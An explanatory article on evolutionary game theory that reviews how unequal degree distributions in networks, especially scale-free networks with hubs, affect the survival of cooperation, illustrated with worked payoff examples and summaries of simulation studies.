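# Degree heterogeneity and the evolution of cooperation on networks

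## What are interaction networks, degree heterogeneity and the games played on them?

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population whose members tend to copy successful strategies. Its standard problem is to explain why cooperation lasts when individuals who take help and give none do better than those who help. One branch of the field places the players on an interaction network, a graph whose nodes are players and whose links connect neighbours. Each player plays only with its neighbours and occasionally copies one of them. In many real networks, a few members have far more neighbours than the rest. Researchers call this inequality degree heterogeneity, or degree disparity, and since 2005 they have disagreed about whether it protects or undermines cooperation.

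Suppose there is no network and everyone meets everyone. A fraction x of the population cooperates, and a cooperator pays a cost c per partner to give that partner a benefit b. A cooperator then earns bx − c per meeting on average and a defector earns bx, so defectors earn c more whatever x is. In their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth show that if players in such a population imitate each other, the share of cooperators falls to zero however many partners each player has and however noisy the copying is. A network can change this outcome because cooperators may end up next to one another, and their benefits then go mostly to other cooperators.

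Researchers disagree about whether unequal networks support cooperation better than equal ones. Santos et al. (2006), building on a 2005 finding for very unequal networks, concluded that more heterogeneity favours cooperation in every dilemma they studied. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* objected early on that the results depend strongly on the dynamics of the game. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, still described an "emerging consensus" that heterogeneity helps, but argued that it rests largely on how a model counts payoffs. Yet Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, describe the conventional view as the opposite, that heterogeneity inhibits cooperation by raising the benefit it needs. Opinion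 has not simply shifted over time, since *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, also from 2025, found that heterogeneity eased the conditions for cooperation. Much of the conflict comes from differences between the models, beginning with the game.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its two simpler versions

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive R, and two defectors each receive P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Because T > R and P > S, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Because R > P, both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

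Four payoffs are awkward to vary all at once, so most work on networks uses a version with one free parameter. The weak prisoner's dilemma sets R = 1 and P = S = 0, and keeps only the temptation T = b, with b > 1. The payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

| Weak prisoner's dilemma | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 |
| Defector | b | 0 |

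The donation game is the game of costs and benefits used above, with b > c > 0:

| Donation game | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

The letter b means different things in the two tables. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, b is the payoff for cheating, so a larger b makes cooperation harder. In the donation game, b is the value of the help, so cooperation gets easier as b grows relative to c. Papers therefore usually report the highest b at which cooperators survive in the first game, and a minimum ratio b/c for cooperation in the second.

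The games also differ in how much a cooperator can lose. In the donation game, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains c whatever its partner does. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the switch gains b − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. Maciejewski and colleagues put the donation game on the same scale by dividing its payoffs by b − c, which gives R = 1, P = 0, T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c). With b/c = 3, for example, T is 1.5 and S is −0.5. A weak prisoner's dilemma with the same temptation has S = 0, so it is a milder game. The difference grows with the number of neighbours. A cooperator surrounded by 99 defectors scores 0 in the weak prisoner's dilemma and −99c in the donation game.

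### Cooperation on a lattice

Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that local interaction alone can keep cooperators alive. They placed players who always cooperate and players who always defect on a square lattice, where each played the weak prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and added up the payoffs. Each site then took the strategy of the highest scorer among its occupant and those neighbours. Szabó and Fáth calculate the scores along a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. A cooperator inside its block has eight cooperating neighbours and scores 8, while one on the border has five and scores 5. A defector on the border earns b from each of its three cooperating neighbours and scores 3b, and the defectors behind it score 0. With b = 1.5 the border defector scores 4.5, less than the cooperators across the border, although it earns more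 from each cooperator it meets. It therefore switches, and the cooperators' block advances, as it does for any b below 5/3. Up to b = 8/3 the block at least does not shrink, because each border cooperator has a neighbour behind it that scores 8.

A lone defector among cooperators at first scores 8b against its neighbours' 7, and all eight copy it. The nine defectors then lower each other's payoffs, and for b between 1 and 7/5 the patch shrinks back to a single site. At higher b, neither strategy takes over. May's *Necessity and Chance* describes a version in which each player also plays against its own site. In that version, clusters of both cooperators and defectors can grow when b lies between 1.8 and 2. The lattice fills with chaotically shifting patterns, and the share of cooperators hovers around 0.318 from almost any starting arrangement.

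May adds that cooperators and defectors still coexist when the sites lie irregularly, when winning involves some chance and when players update one at a time. The range of b that allows coexistence can change, however. Szabó and Fáth simulated a lattice with four neighbours per player, noisy copying and one update at a time. At one moderate noise level, cooperators died out once b passed about 1.07, far below the thresholds of the original model. The copying rule therefore matters a good deal even where every player has the same number of neighbours.

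### Degree and the measure η

A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. The average degree of a network is ⟨k⟩, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. The measure of degree heterogeneity is

η = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩².

Squaring gives large degrees extra weight, so a few players with very many neighbours, known as hubs, raise η sharply. It can also be written as η = 1 + Var(k)/⟨k⟩², where Var(k) is the variance of the degrees. In a regular network, where everyone has the same degree, η is therefore at its minimum of 1, and any spread in the degrees raises it.

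A star is the extreme case. In a star of 100 nodes, one hub is linked to 99 players who have no other neighbours. The degrees add up to 99 + 99 = 198, so ⟨k⟩ = 1.98. Their squares add up to 99² + 99 = 9,900, so ⟨k²⟩ = 99. This gives η = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² = 99/1.98² ≈ 25.

η also measures how much better connected a typical neighbour is than a typical player, which matters when strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour. If we pick a link at random and then one of its two ends at random, the player there has on average η times the mean degree ⟨k⟩, because well-connected players are at the end of many links. In the star, that player is the hub half the time, with degree 99, and an outer player half the time, with degree 1. The average is 50, about 25 times the mean degree of 1.98.

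Four kinds of artificial network are common in the research. In a random regular network, links are random except that every player has the same degree, so η = 1. In an Erdős-Rényi network, each pair of nodes is linked with the same small probability, so degrees vary by chance around the average. In a large network of this kind, η is 1 + 1/⟨k⟩, or 1.25 at an average degree of 4.

Scale-free networks are much more unequal. Their degrees follow a power law, in which the proportion of players with degree k falls off as k to the power −γ. With γ = 3, a degree ten times larger is a thousand times rarer. Such high degrees are still far more common than in an Erdős-Rényi network, where a player with 40 neighbours practically never occurs if the average degree is 4. A random scale-free network is built by drawing each node's degree from the power law and then joining the nodes at random to match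 those degrees. A Barabási-Albert (BA) network grows one node at a time, and each new node makes a fixed number of links to existing nodes, with a probability proportional to their degree. Early nodes collect links and so attract more. The result is a power law with γ = 3, and the oldest hubs are linked to one another.

Two networks can thus have the same degrees, and the same η, even if their hubs are connected quite differently. When γ is 3 or less, η keeps growing with the size of the network, because larger networks have room for larger hubs. For a scale-free network of only 100 players with an average degree of about 4, Wang and colleagues report η = 2.07, far from the star's value.

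### Counting payoffs

On a regular network, every player plays the same number of games. When degrees differ, modellers have to choose how to compare a player who has played fifty games with one who has played two. They can use the accumulated payoff, which is the sum of a player's payoffs over all its neighbours, or the average payoff, which is that sum divided by the player's degree.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, ten of whom cooperate, has an accumulated payoff of 10 and an average payoff of 0.5. A neighbouring defector with only two neighbours, both cooperators, accumulates 3 and averages 1.5. The defector therefore has reason to copy the hub if players compare accumulated payoffs, but the hub has reason to copy the defector if they compare averages.

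Accumulating payoffs suits cases where each interaction brings in something real, such as food or money, and more partners mean more of it. Averaging removes the hub's built-in advantage, but Maciejewski and colleagues point out that it also makes players in effect play different games, whereas with accumulated payoffs they all play the same game at different rates. Under averaging, a single game counts for one fiftieth of the score of a player with fifty neighbours and for half the score of a player with two. The choice matters little on regular networks, because dividing everyone's payoff by the same k only makes payoff differences smaller, which amounts to weaker selection. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, could therefore sum payoffs on graphs of uniform degree without affecting which strategy selection favours.

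### Copying neighbours

Under proportional imitation, player i picks one neighbour j at random and compares payoffs, written Πᵢ and Πⱼ. If the neighbour has earned no more, nothing happens. If it has earned more, i copies its strategy with probability

(Πⱼ − Πᵢ) / U₀,

where U₀ is a constant large enough to keep the result at or below 1. For accumulated payoffs in the weak prisoner's dilemma a suitable U₀ is b times the larger of the two players' degrees, since no payoff gap can exceed that. In the example above, the defector that compares itself with the hub copies it with probability (10 − 3)/(20 × 1.5), or about 23%. With average payoffs U₀ is just b, and a hub that happens to compare itself with this defector copies it with probability (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5, or about 67%. The rule never leads a player to copy somebody who does worse.

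Death-birth updating has its origin in biology. A random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* offers a second reading as social learning, in which a random player decides to give up its strategy and chooses among those of its neighbours. Either way, player i takes the strategy of neighbour j with probability

Fⱼ / (sum of F over all neighbours of i),

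where F is a player's fitness. The updating player's own payoff has no part in this. It abandons its strategy however well that strategy was doing, and it may pick up a worse one.

This rule favours hubs even when payoffs make no difference. Maciejewski and colleagues give the example of three players in a row, each equally likely to die. When an end player dies, which happens two times in three, the middle player's strategy always fills the gap. When the middle player dies, each end player has an even chance of replacing it, so each passes on its strategy in one round out of six. The middle player therefore passes on its strategy four times as often as either end player, though it lives no longer. If a player instead reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour (birth-death updating), players with few neighbours have the advantage.

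Fitness depends on payoff through a parameter δ, the strength of selection. A common form, used in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026), is F = exp(δu), where u is the payoff. For small δ this is nearly the same as the other usual form, F = 1 + δu. Suppose a player under death-birth updating has four neighbours, one with a payoff of 1 and three with 0. If δ = 5, the player copies the neighbour with a payoff of 1 98% of the time. If δ = 0.01, it does so 25.2% of the time, compared with 25% under random choice. Weak selection is the limit in which δ approaches zero. Chance then decides almost every act of copying, and the game tilts the odds only slightly over a very long run. Szabó and Fáth consider weak selection adequate for biological systems in which a change of strategy has little effect on overall fitness. It also makes exact mathematics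 possible, because one can treat the game as a small correction to pure chance. Under strong selection, payoff differences largely decide who copies whom. Proportional imitation counts as strong selection, since it has no δ to reduce and never lets a worse strategy replace a better one.

The strength of selection also affects what researchers measure. Under strong selection, they usually simulate many rounds and record the share of cooperators at which the population settles. Under weak selection, they measure the fixation probability, the chance that a single cooperator's strategy eventually takes over a population of defectors. Without selection, this chance is 1/N in a population of N players if the first cooperator is equally likely to appear anywhere. Wang and colleagues say that selection favours cooperation when the chance exceeds 1/N. Wang instead requires it to exceed the chance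 that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. The critical ratio, (b/c)*, is the value of b/c at which the chosen condition begins to hold. Maciejewski and colleagues showed that on unequal networks new mutants may be more likely to arise at some positions than at others, which changes their chances of taking over and makes the usual comparison invalid unless the measure corrects for it.

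Two research traditions have grown up around different combinations of these choices, one relying mainly on simulation and the other mainly on mathematical analysis:

| | Simulation tradition | Weak-selection tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Game | weak prisoner's dilemma | donation game |
| Payoff | accumulated | average |
| Copying | proportional imitation | death-birth updating |
| Selection | strong | weak |
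| Measure | long-run share of cooperators | critical ratio (b/c)* |

The columns describe common practice, and individual studies depart from it. For instance, a model with accumulated payoffs does not mathematically require strong selection, and Maciejewski and colleagues ran the same imitation rule with both ways of counting payoffs.

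## Why were scale-free networks thought to favour cooperation?

In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation. Cooperators did far better than on lattices. Szabó and Fáth compared these results with those for two lattices, each at the level of copying noise most favourable to cooperators. Players had an average of four neighbours on all the networks. On the lattices, cooperators died out once b passed a threshold, but on BA networks their share stayed high over the whole range of b. It was higher still on another kind of growing scale-free network, which has triangles of mutually linked players throughout.

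Other groups reproduced the result. Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, simulated BA networks of 10,000 players and found that everyone ended up cooperating for b up to 1.4. Some cooperators survived up to b = 2, and raising b to 3 did not change this. They already called the link between scale-free networks and cooperation "conventional wisdom".

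### Three dilemmas on four networks

The 2005 study covered the prisoner's dilemma and the milder snowdrift game, but varied only one payoff parameter in each. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (2006), tested whether the result held more widely. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0, and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. When T is above 1, a player does better by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating. When S is below 0, a cooperator who meets a defector does worse than if both had defected. Both conditions hold in the prisoner's dilemma, and only one holds in each of two milder games.

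In the snowdrift game, T > 1 > S > 0. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each rather let the other shovel, but each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, 1 > T > 0 > S. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, so each does best to hunt the stag if the other does and to give up otherwise.

Apart from the complete network, in which everyone plays everyone, the populations had 10,000 players with four neighbours on average. The links between players were fixed. Half the players, chosen at random, began as cooperators. In each generation every player played once with each neighbour and added up the payoffs, and then all players updated simultaneously by proportional imitation. The constant U₀ was the larger of the two players' degrees multiplied by max(T, 1) − min(S, 0), the widest possible payoff gap in a single game. After 10,000 generations, the researchers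 averaged the share of cooperators over another 1,000. They ran 100 simulations for each pair of T and S values, ten on each of ten networks.

Besides the complete network, they used three kinds of sparse network. Single-scale networks have random links and mildly unequal degrees, with no large hubs. The second kind was BA networks, and they made the third, random scale-free networks, from these by repeatedly swapping the ends of pairs of links. The swaps leave every player's degree, and therefore η, unchanged, but they remove the tendency of the oldest hubs to be neighbours.

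The complete network provides the baseline, and simple arithmetic explains its results. If a fraction x of the players cooperates, a cooperator earns x + S(1 − x) per meeting and a defector earns Tx. In the prisoner's dilemma the defector earns more at every x. In the other two games the incomes are equal at

x* = S / (S + T − 1).

In the snowdrift game the population settles at x*, because each strategy does better than the other when it is rarer than at x*. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, half the players cooperate. In the stag hunt, cooperators take over if they start above x* and die out if they start below it. The simulations began with half the players cooperating, so on the complete network cooperators won the stag hunt when 1 + S > T and lost otherwise.

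| Network | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | cooperators die out | both strategies coexist | cooperators win only if 1 + S > T |
| Single-scale | cooperators survive in part of the range | defectors prevail only at higher T | cooperators hold out in some cases where 1 + S < T |
| Random scale-free | both strategies coexist over a wider range | cooperators dominate at every T | cooperators survive in cases where 1 + S < T |
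| BA | cooperators survive at more negative S | defectors disappear | cooperators eliminate defectors where the two coexisted on random scale-free networks |

Cooperation increased in all three games with each step down the table. On the scale-free networks, raising T had almost no effect, but a negative S remained a serious obstacle. In the prisoner's dilemma, lowering S shifted the boundary between survival and extinction of cooperators much more than raising T did. The 2005 study used the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which S = 0, so it did not test the negative values of S that harm cooperators most on these networks.

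### Long-range links and unequal degrees

Santos and colleagues explain the results by two opposing effects. On a lattice, cooperators survive in compact blocks whose inner members earn from one another. Random networks contain many links between players who are otherwise far apart, so most members of a cooperating group have some contact with defectors. This makes the group easier to invade, especially when S is negative and each contact with a defector lowers a cooperator's payoff.

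Unequal degrees more than make up for this, because players with more neighbours play more games. A cooperator with N₁ neighbours, N_D of whom defect, earns N₁ + (S − 1)N_D. A defector with N₂ neighbours, N_D of whom also defect, earns (N₂ − N_D)T. Take T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and two defecting neighbours each. If both players have four neighbours, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 3. If the cooperator has 20 neighbours, it earns 17 to the defector's 3. If the defector has 20 neighbours, however, it earns 27.

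Unequal degrees thus amplify the income of whichever strategy occupies the hubs, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why cooperators should end up there. The comparison in the table also does not isolate the effect of degrees, because a single-scale network is sparse as well as unequal, and sparse networks can protect cooperators even when all degrees are equal. Szabó and Fáth report simulations by Santos and Pacheco in which cooperators could survive on a ring where every player had the same number of neighbours, z, for any z from 4 to about 64.

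Small-world networks, which start as a ring and then have some of their links replaced by random ones, allow a cleaner test. The usual replacement method makes degrees slightly unequal, but another version keeps them all equal. Santos and co-workers compared the two in 2005 and found that unequal degrees have a detectable effect on cooperation, though a weaker one than on scale-free networks. When every node had four neighbours, adding random links lowered cooperation if b was below a threshold and raised it if b was above the threshold.

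The comparison between the two scale-free networks avoids this difficulty because their degrees are identical. The additional cooperation on BA networks must therefore come from who links to whom. Santos and colleagues attribute it to the links among the oldest hubs, which let cooperators form a compact cluster again, at least among the best-connected players. *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* describes the same pattern on scale-free networks, where the players who never stop cooperating form one connected group that contains the hubs.

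### How a cooperating hub beats a defecting hub

Suppose that players of every degree have the same proportion, l, of cooperating neighbours. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator with k neighbours then earns kl, and a defector with k neighbours earns bkl. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2009) uses this assumption to work out who can copy whom. A defector with k neighbours copies a cooperator only if the cooperator has more than bk neighbours, while a cooperator with k neighbours can copy any defector who has more than k/b.

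With b = 1.5, a defector with four neighbours can copy only cooperators with seven or more, while a cooperator with four neighbours can copy any defector with three or more. If everyone has four neighbours, defectors never switch and cooperation dies out. Unequal degrees make switching possible, but a defector can still be copied by neighbours with a wider range of degrees than a cooperator can. When the researchers solved their equations for a power-law network, cooperation lasted if all players above a certain degree started as cooperators. When starting strategies were random, the equations did not reproduce the cooperation seen in simulations.

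A hub's neighbours copy the hub, so its strategy determines whether they will cooperate or defect. Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco analysed this in 2006 using two linked hubs, one cooperating and one defecting.

Suppose a cooperating hub is linked to a defecting hub, and each has 20 further neighbours that have no other links, half of which cooperate. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, the defecting hub earns 1.5 from each of its ten cooperating outer neighbours and 1.5 from the cooperating hub, for a total of 16.5. The cooperating hub earns 1 from each of its ten cooperating outer neighbours and nothing from the defecting hub, for a total of 10, so defection looks like the better strategy at this point.

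Each outer player can copy only its own hub. Both hubs have 21 neighbours, so U₀ is 21 × 1.5 = 31.5. A cooperator next to the defecting hub earns 0 and copies the hub with probability 16.5/31.5, or about 0.52. A defector next to the cooperating hub earns 1.5 and copies that hub with probability (10 − 1.5)/31.5, or about 0.27. Both hubs therefore spread their strategies, but each new copier lowers the defecting hub's payoff by 1.5 or raises the cooperating hub's by 1. After one round, the defecting hub earns about 8.6 on average and the cooperating hub about 12.7.

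Once all the outer players have copied their hubs, the defecting hub earns only 1.5, all of it from the cooperating hub, which earns 20. If the defecting hub compares itself with the cooperating hub, it switches to cooperation with probability (20 − 1.5)/31.5, or about 0.59. It picks the cooperating hub in only one of every 21 comparisons, so the switch takes about 36 rounds on average. The cooperating hub is much less likely to switch to defection, with a chance of about 1% in the first round and zero once it has the higher income.

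At first, the converted hub's neighbours keep defecting. The hub now cooperates with 20 defectors and earns just 1, from the other hub, while each of those defectors earns 1.5 from it. They have no reason to copy it, and it may even copy one of them and defect again. If the two stars had no contact with anyone else, the spread of cooperation could stall here. But if the hub has even one cooperating outer neighbour, it earns 2 and its defecting neighbours begin to copy it.

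In a full network, outer players have other neighbours from whom they can pick up cooperation. Szabó and Fáth represented this outside influence by letting the outer players copy one another at random with probability 0.1. They simulated two hubs with 49 outer neighbours each at b = 1.5 and averaged 1,000 runs. Cooperation spread around the cooperating hub and shrank around the defecting hub, until the cooperating hub had the highest income and the others copied it. The mechanism works only if the hubs have many neighbours and the outside influence is moderate, but the two hubs need not be exactly the same size.

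The arithmetic also explains why T and S had different effects in the 2006 results. When each hub has n outer neighbours, the defecting hub ends up earning b and the cooperating hub n, so the cooperating hub earns more whenever b is smaller than n. Raising the temptation from 1.5 to 2 therefore makes little difference to a hub with 20 or 50 neighbours. A negative S affects the cooperating hub from the start, because the hub loses something to every defecting neighbour. In the example, its initial income falls from 10 to 10 + 11S. At S = −0.5 that is 4.5, and its defecting neighbours copy it with a probability of only 0.07. Below about S = −0.77, it earns less than those neighbours, and they stop copying it.

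### Removing the links between hubs

The defecting hub in the example switches because it has a rich cooperator among its neighbours. Without a direct link between the hubs, each would compare itself only with poorer players and keep its strategy. In simulations, cooperation falls when hubs lose their links to one another, but accounts differ on how far. According to Szabó and Fáth, cooperation "evaporates" when those links are removed. Poncela and colleagues describe a marked fall that still leaves more cooperation than on networks whose nodes have similar degrees.

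Their own simulations support the milder description. They reshuffled the links of BA networks with 4,000 players and an average of four neighbours each, keeping all degrees the same, and ran 1,000 simulations for each value of b. Cooperators survived at higher values of b than on Erdős-Rényi networks, though not as high as on the original BA networks. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since reshuffling leaves some hubs linked by chance, whereas cutting all hub-to-hub links does not. Players with high degrees were still the most likely to cooperate, but there were fewer permanent cooperators, and they sometimes split into separate clusters.

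Li and colleagues tested a network in which hubs are far apart from the start. Each newcomer links to a small set of active players, one of whom then retires and receives no more links. Well-connected players are less likely to retire, so hubs still form, and the degrees follow the same power law as in a BA network (γ = 3). But old hubs do not link to new ones, so the network forms a long chain. The shortest path between two players with at least 50 neighbours passed through more than 100 others on average, compared with slightly more than one in a BA network.

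At b = 2 and an average degree of 4, this chain-like network had half as many cooperators as a BA network. At an average degree of 8, it had none, while about 40% of the players on the BA network still cooperated. A player's neighbours in the chain-like network are often neighbours of one another, which has helped cooperation on some other scale-free networks but did not make up for the distance between hubs here.

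To see why distance matters, Li and colleagues placed a single player between a cooperating hub and a defecting hub, each with 50 neighbours. When the middle player defects, it earns 1.5 from the cooperating hub. If it compares itself with that hub, it switches to cooperation with a probability of about 0.65. Once it cooperates, it earns only 1 and gives 1.5 to the defecting hub. The defecting hub has no reason to copy a neighbour that earns less, but the middle player can return to defection by copying the defecting hub. The middle player therefore keeps switching while the defecting hub keeps defecting.

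They also simulated the two cases, starting with one hub as a defector and all the outer players as cooperators. When the hubs were directly linked, cooperation around the defecting hub fell almost to zero, then recovered completely after that hub switched to cooperating. When ten players separated the hubs, cooperation around the defecting hub fell almost to zero and stayed there, while about half of the players in between cooperated at any one time.

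*Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) argues that a direct link between hubs can also let a defecting hub undermine a cooperating one. In the two-hub example, this can happen only while the defecting hub still has enough cooperating neighbours to exploit. The danger is still real, because a hub's neighbours follow it when it changes strategy. Szabó and Fáth cite a 2002 model with a few especially influential players, in which cooperation dropped sharply whenever one of them switched to defection.

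### Population size and the assumptions behind the result

The effect does not require a very large population. Santos and colleagues obtained the same results with populations from about 100 to 100,000 players, though in the smallest ones, chance events in building the network and in copying made individual outcomes less clear-cut. Hubs in a network of 100 players are small, so the mechanism does not seem to depend on the very large hubs found in large scale-free networks.

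The results also stayed qualitatively the same when players updated one at a time instead of all together, and when Santos and colleagues replaced the linear copying formula with other functions that rise with the payoff difference. There is less agreement about how many links are best. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperation on scale-free networks increases with the average degree, the opposite of what happens on regular networks. In simulations by Li and colleagues, however, the advantage of scale-free networks shrank as the average degree grew.

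These checks all assume that each player's payoffs are added up across its neighbours and that players copy only neighbours who earn more. Szabó and Fáth warn that both assumptions favour cooperators with many neighbours. In simulations they cite, dividing payoffs by degree removed most of the gain in cooperation. Maciejewski and colleagues found that this averaging can remove the gain altogether.

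The simulations by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts also all began with half the players cooperating, which may have affected the results. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, later concluded that cooperators and defectors coexist on networks with equal degrees, while unequal networks turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game for the population as a whole. In a coordination game, such as the stag hunt, a strategy does better the more common it is. A population that starts with many cooperators may then move towards full cooperation, and one that starts with few may lose them all. Success from an even split therefore does not show that a few cooperators could spread through a population of defectors.

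Researchers still build on the BA result. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) adds a cost for maintaining each link. As this cost rises, the share of cooperators drops abruptly from almost the whole population to a much smaller fraction, and the drop is sharper in larger populations. Hubs have the most links and so bear the highest total cost, which reduces the high total incomes that lead other players to copy them.

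## How do clusters of cooperators survive on equal and unequal networks?

If half of a population cooperates on average, the same players may be cooperating all the time, or everyone may be switching back and forth. Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo, Floría and Moreno distinguished these possibilities in their 2007 paper *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*. They simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma, with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, on BA and Erdős-Rényi networks of 4,000 players with an average degree of 4. Each player was equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector. They waited at least 5,000 generations, until the share of cooperators had stopped drifting, then recorded each player's strategy for another 10,000. They averaged their results over at least 1,000 runs.

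### Three classes of player

Permanent cooperators cooperated in every recorded generation, permanent defectors never did, and switching players alternated between the two strategies. Over a wide range of b, the switching players were the largest class. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, therefore split the average share of cooperators, c, into two parts:

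c = ρ_c + ρ_f φ

Here ρ_c is the proportion of players who always cooperate, ρ_f is the proportion who switch, and φ is the fraction of time that switching players spend cooperating. If 20% of players always cooperate and 60% switch, with the switching players cooperating half the time, then c is 50%.

On Erdős-Rényi networks with b just above 1, all the cooperation comes from permanent cooperators. Over a range of higher b, almost everyone switches between cooperating and defecting. On Barabási-Albert networks, switching players contribute to cooperation at every b above 1 but never make up nearly the whole population.

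A permanent cooperator cannot have a permanent defector as a neighbour. Except at particular values of b, their payoffs always differ, so in every generation the one with the lower payoff has some chance of copying the other, and eventually one of them will switch. If a network has both kinds of permanent player, players who keep switching strategy must therefore separate them.

A simulation lasts a limited time, so a player who never switches strategy during it may only be slow to switch. In *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008) proved that all three classes can last forever on one kind of network. This network has a defecting hub and a cooperating hub, which are not linked to each other. Both hubs are linked to every member of a middle group, whose members may also be linked to one another. Of the two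 hubs, only the cooperating one is linked to a second group, made up of cooperators.

Suppose b = 1.5 and no middle player has more than four neighbours within the middle group. The defecting hub could only copy a middle cooperator that earned more than it did. A middle cooperator with m cooperating neighbours in that group earns m + 1, including 1 from the cooperating hub. But the defecting hub earns b from this cooperator and from each of those m neighbours, at least b(m + 1) in all, so it never switches. The cooperating hub could only copy a middle defector, which earns at most 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, so eight cooperators in the hub's own group are enough to keep its income higher. The members of this group never meet a defector, so they never switch either. One of the hubs always has the opposite strategy to a middle player and earns more, so every middle player keeps switching. Two directly linked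 hubs, by contrast, tend to end up with the same strategy. Floría and colleagues point out that simulations on scale-free networks often produce arrangements like theirs.

### When is a group of cooperators safe?

A cooperator core is a connected group of permanent cooperators. To see what keeps one together, consider a member with k_c cooperating neighbours. In the weak prisoner's dilemma it earns k_c, because its defecting neighbours bring it nothing. A defecting neighbour that itself has m cooperating neighbours earns bm. The member copies only richer players, so it is safe from this neighbour as long as bm is no greater than k_c, or

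m ≤ k_c / b.

A core is stable if this condition holds for every defecting neighbour of every member. It has to hold at every moment because the players around the core keep switching.

Suppose three cooperators, A, B and C, are all neighbours of one another, and each has one further neighbour outside the group. With b = 1.5, each earns 2 from the other two, and k_c/b is 1.33, so A is safe from a defecting outside neighbour, X, only if X has no other cooperating neighbour. X then earns 1.5, and A does not copy it. But if X has two other neighbours and one of them starts to cooperate, X earns 3. A compares itself with X one time in three and then copies it with probability (3 − 2)/(3 × 1.5), or about 0.22, so it has a 7% chance of switching in each generation. Once A defects, it earns 3 from B and C while they earn only 1 from each other, so they are likely to defect too.

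If A gains another 18 cooperating neighbours who have no other links, it earns 20, and a defecting neighbour would need at least 14 cooperating neighbours to earn more. X has only three neighbours, so A will never copy it. The 18 new players compare themselves only with A, so they also keep cooperating. B and C may still copy defectors among their own outside neighbours, but A remains a cooperator and they can copy it again later.

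The condition also limits how large b can be. A defecting neighbour of a core member earns at least b, because it has at least one cooperating neighbour, the member itself. Any member with a defecting neighbour therefore needs at least two cooperating ones. Where there are no hubs, this favours closed loops such as the triangle, and Poncela and colleagues found loops on Erdős-Rényi networks at high b, when few permanent cooperators remained. Two cooperating neighbours protect a member only up to b = 2. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that on Erdős-Rényi networks the probability of any core existing drops suddenly to zero at exactly that value.

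This condition applies to proportional imitation. If players instead copy their best-scoring neighbour, as in Nowak and May's lattice model, a low-scoring cooperator is safe as long as one of its cooperating neighbours outscores all its defecting neighbours. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, used this rule to compare a lattice with a random regular network, each with 10,000 players who all had eight neighbours. On the lattice, the only stable clusters at b of 5/3 or more were solid rectangles of 3 × 3 players or larger. A 3 × 3 block is the smallest with an inner player who scores 8, which protects the rest of the block up to b = 8/3, as in the larger blocks described earlier. On the random regular network, the most common survivors above about b = 1.5 were stars, each made up of one player and its eight neighbours. The outer players score only 1 each, less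 than the defectors around them, but they keep cooperating because they copy the central player, who scores 8.

Rectangular clusters of cooperators last but rarely form. On the lattice, the share of cooperators fell from 0.43 at b = 1.60 to about 0.0002 at b = 1.67. Because the rectangles survive, Segovia-Martin attributes this collapse to less compact clusters, which are common just below the threshold and then become unstable. The rectangles' survival also depends on the copying rule. Under proportional imitation, a corner player in the 3 × 3 block earns 3 and eventually compares itself with a neighbouring defector that earns 3b, so the block is not a stable core at any b above 1.

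### One core or many

On Erdős-Rényi networks, the permanent cooperators form a single core only when b is close to 1. As b rises, the core breaks into several pieces, each surrounded by switching players. To see how exposed the pieces were, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues measured the fraction of permanent cooperators with at least one switching neighbour. That fraction jumps at low values of b, and the number of permanent cooperators falls abruptly. The permanent defectors first appear in several separate clusters, which merge into one before cooperation disappears.

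On BA networks, the permanent cooperators formed a single core at every value of b where any remained, and this core always contained the hubs. The permanent defectors stayed divided into several clusters until they had taken over the whole network. Many members of the core had only permanent cooperators as neighbours, so defectors could not reach them directly, and the steady payoffs of these members supported the players at the edge. As b rose, the core gradually lost its outer layer.

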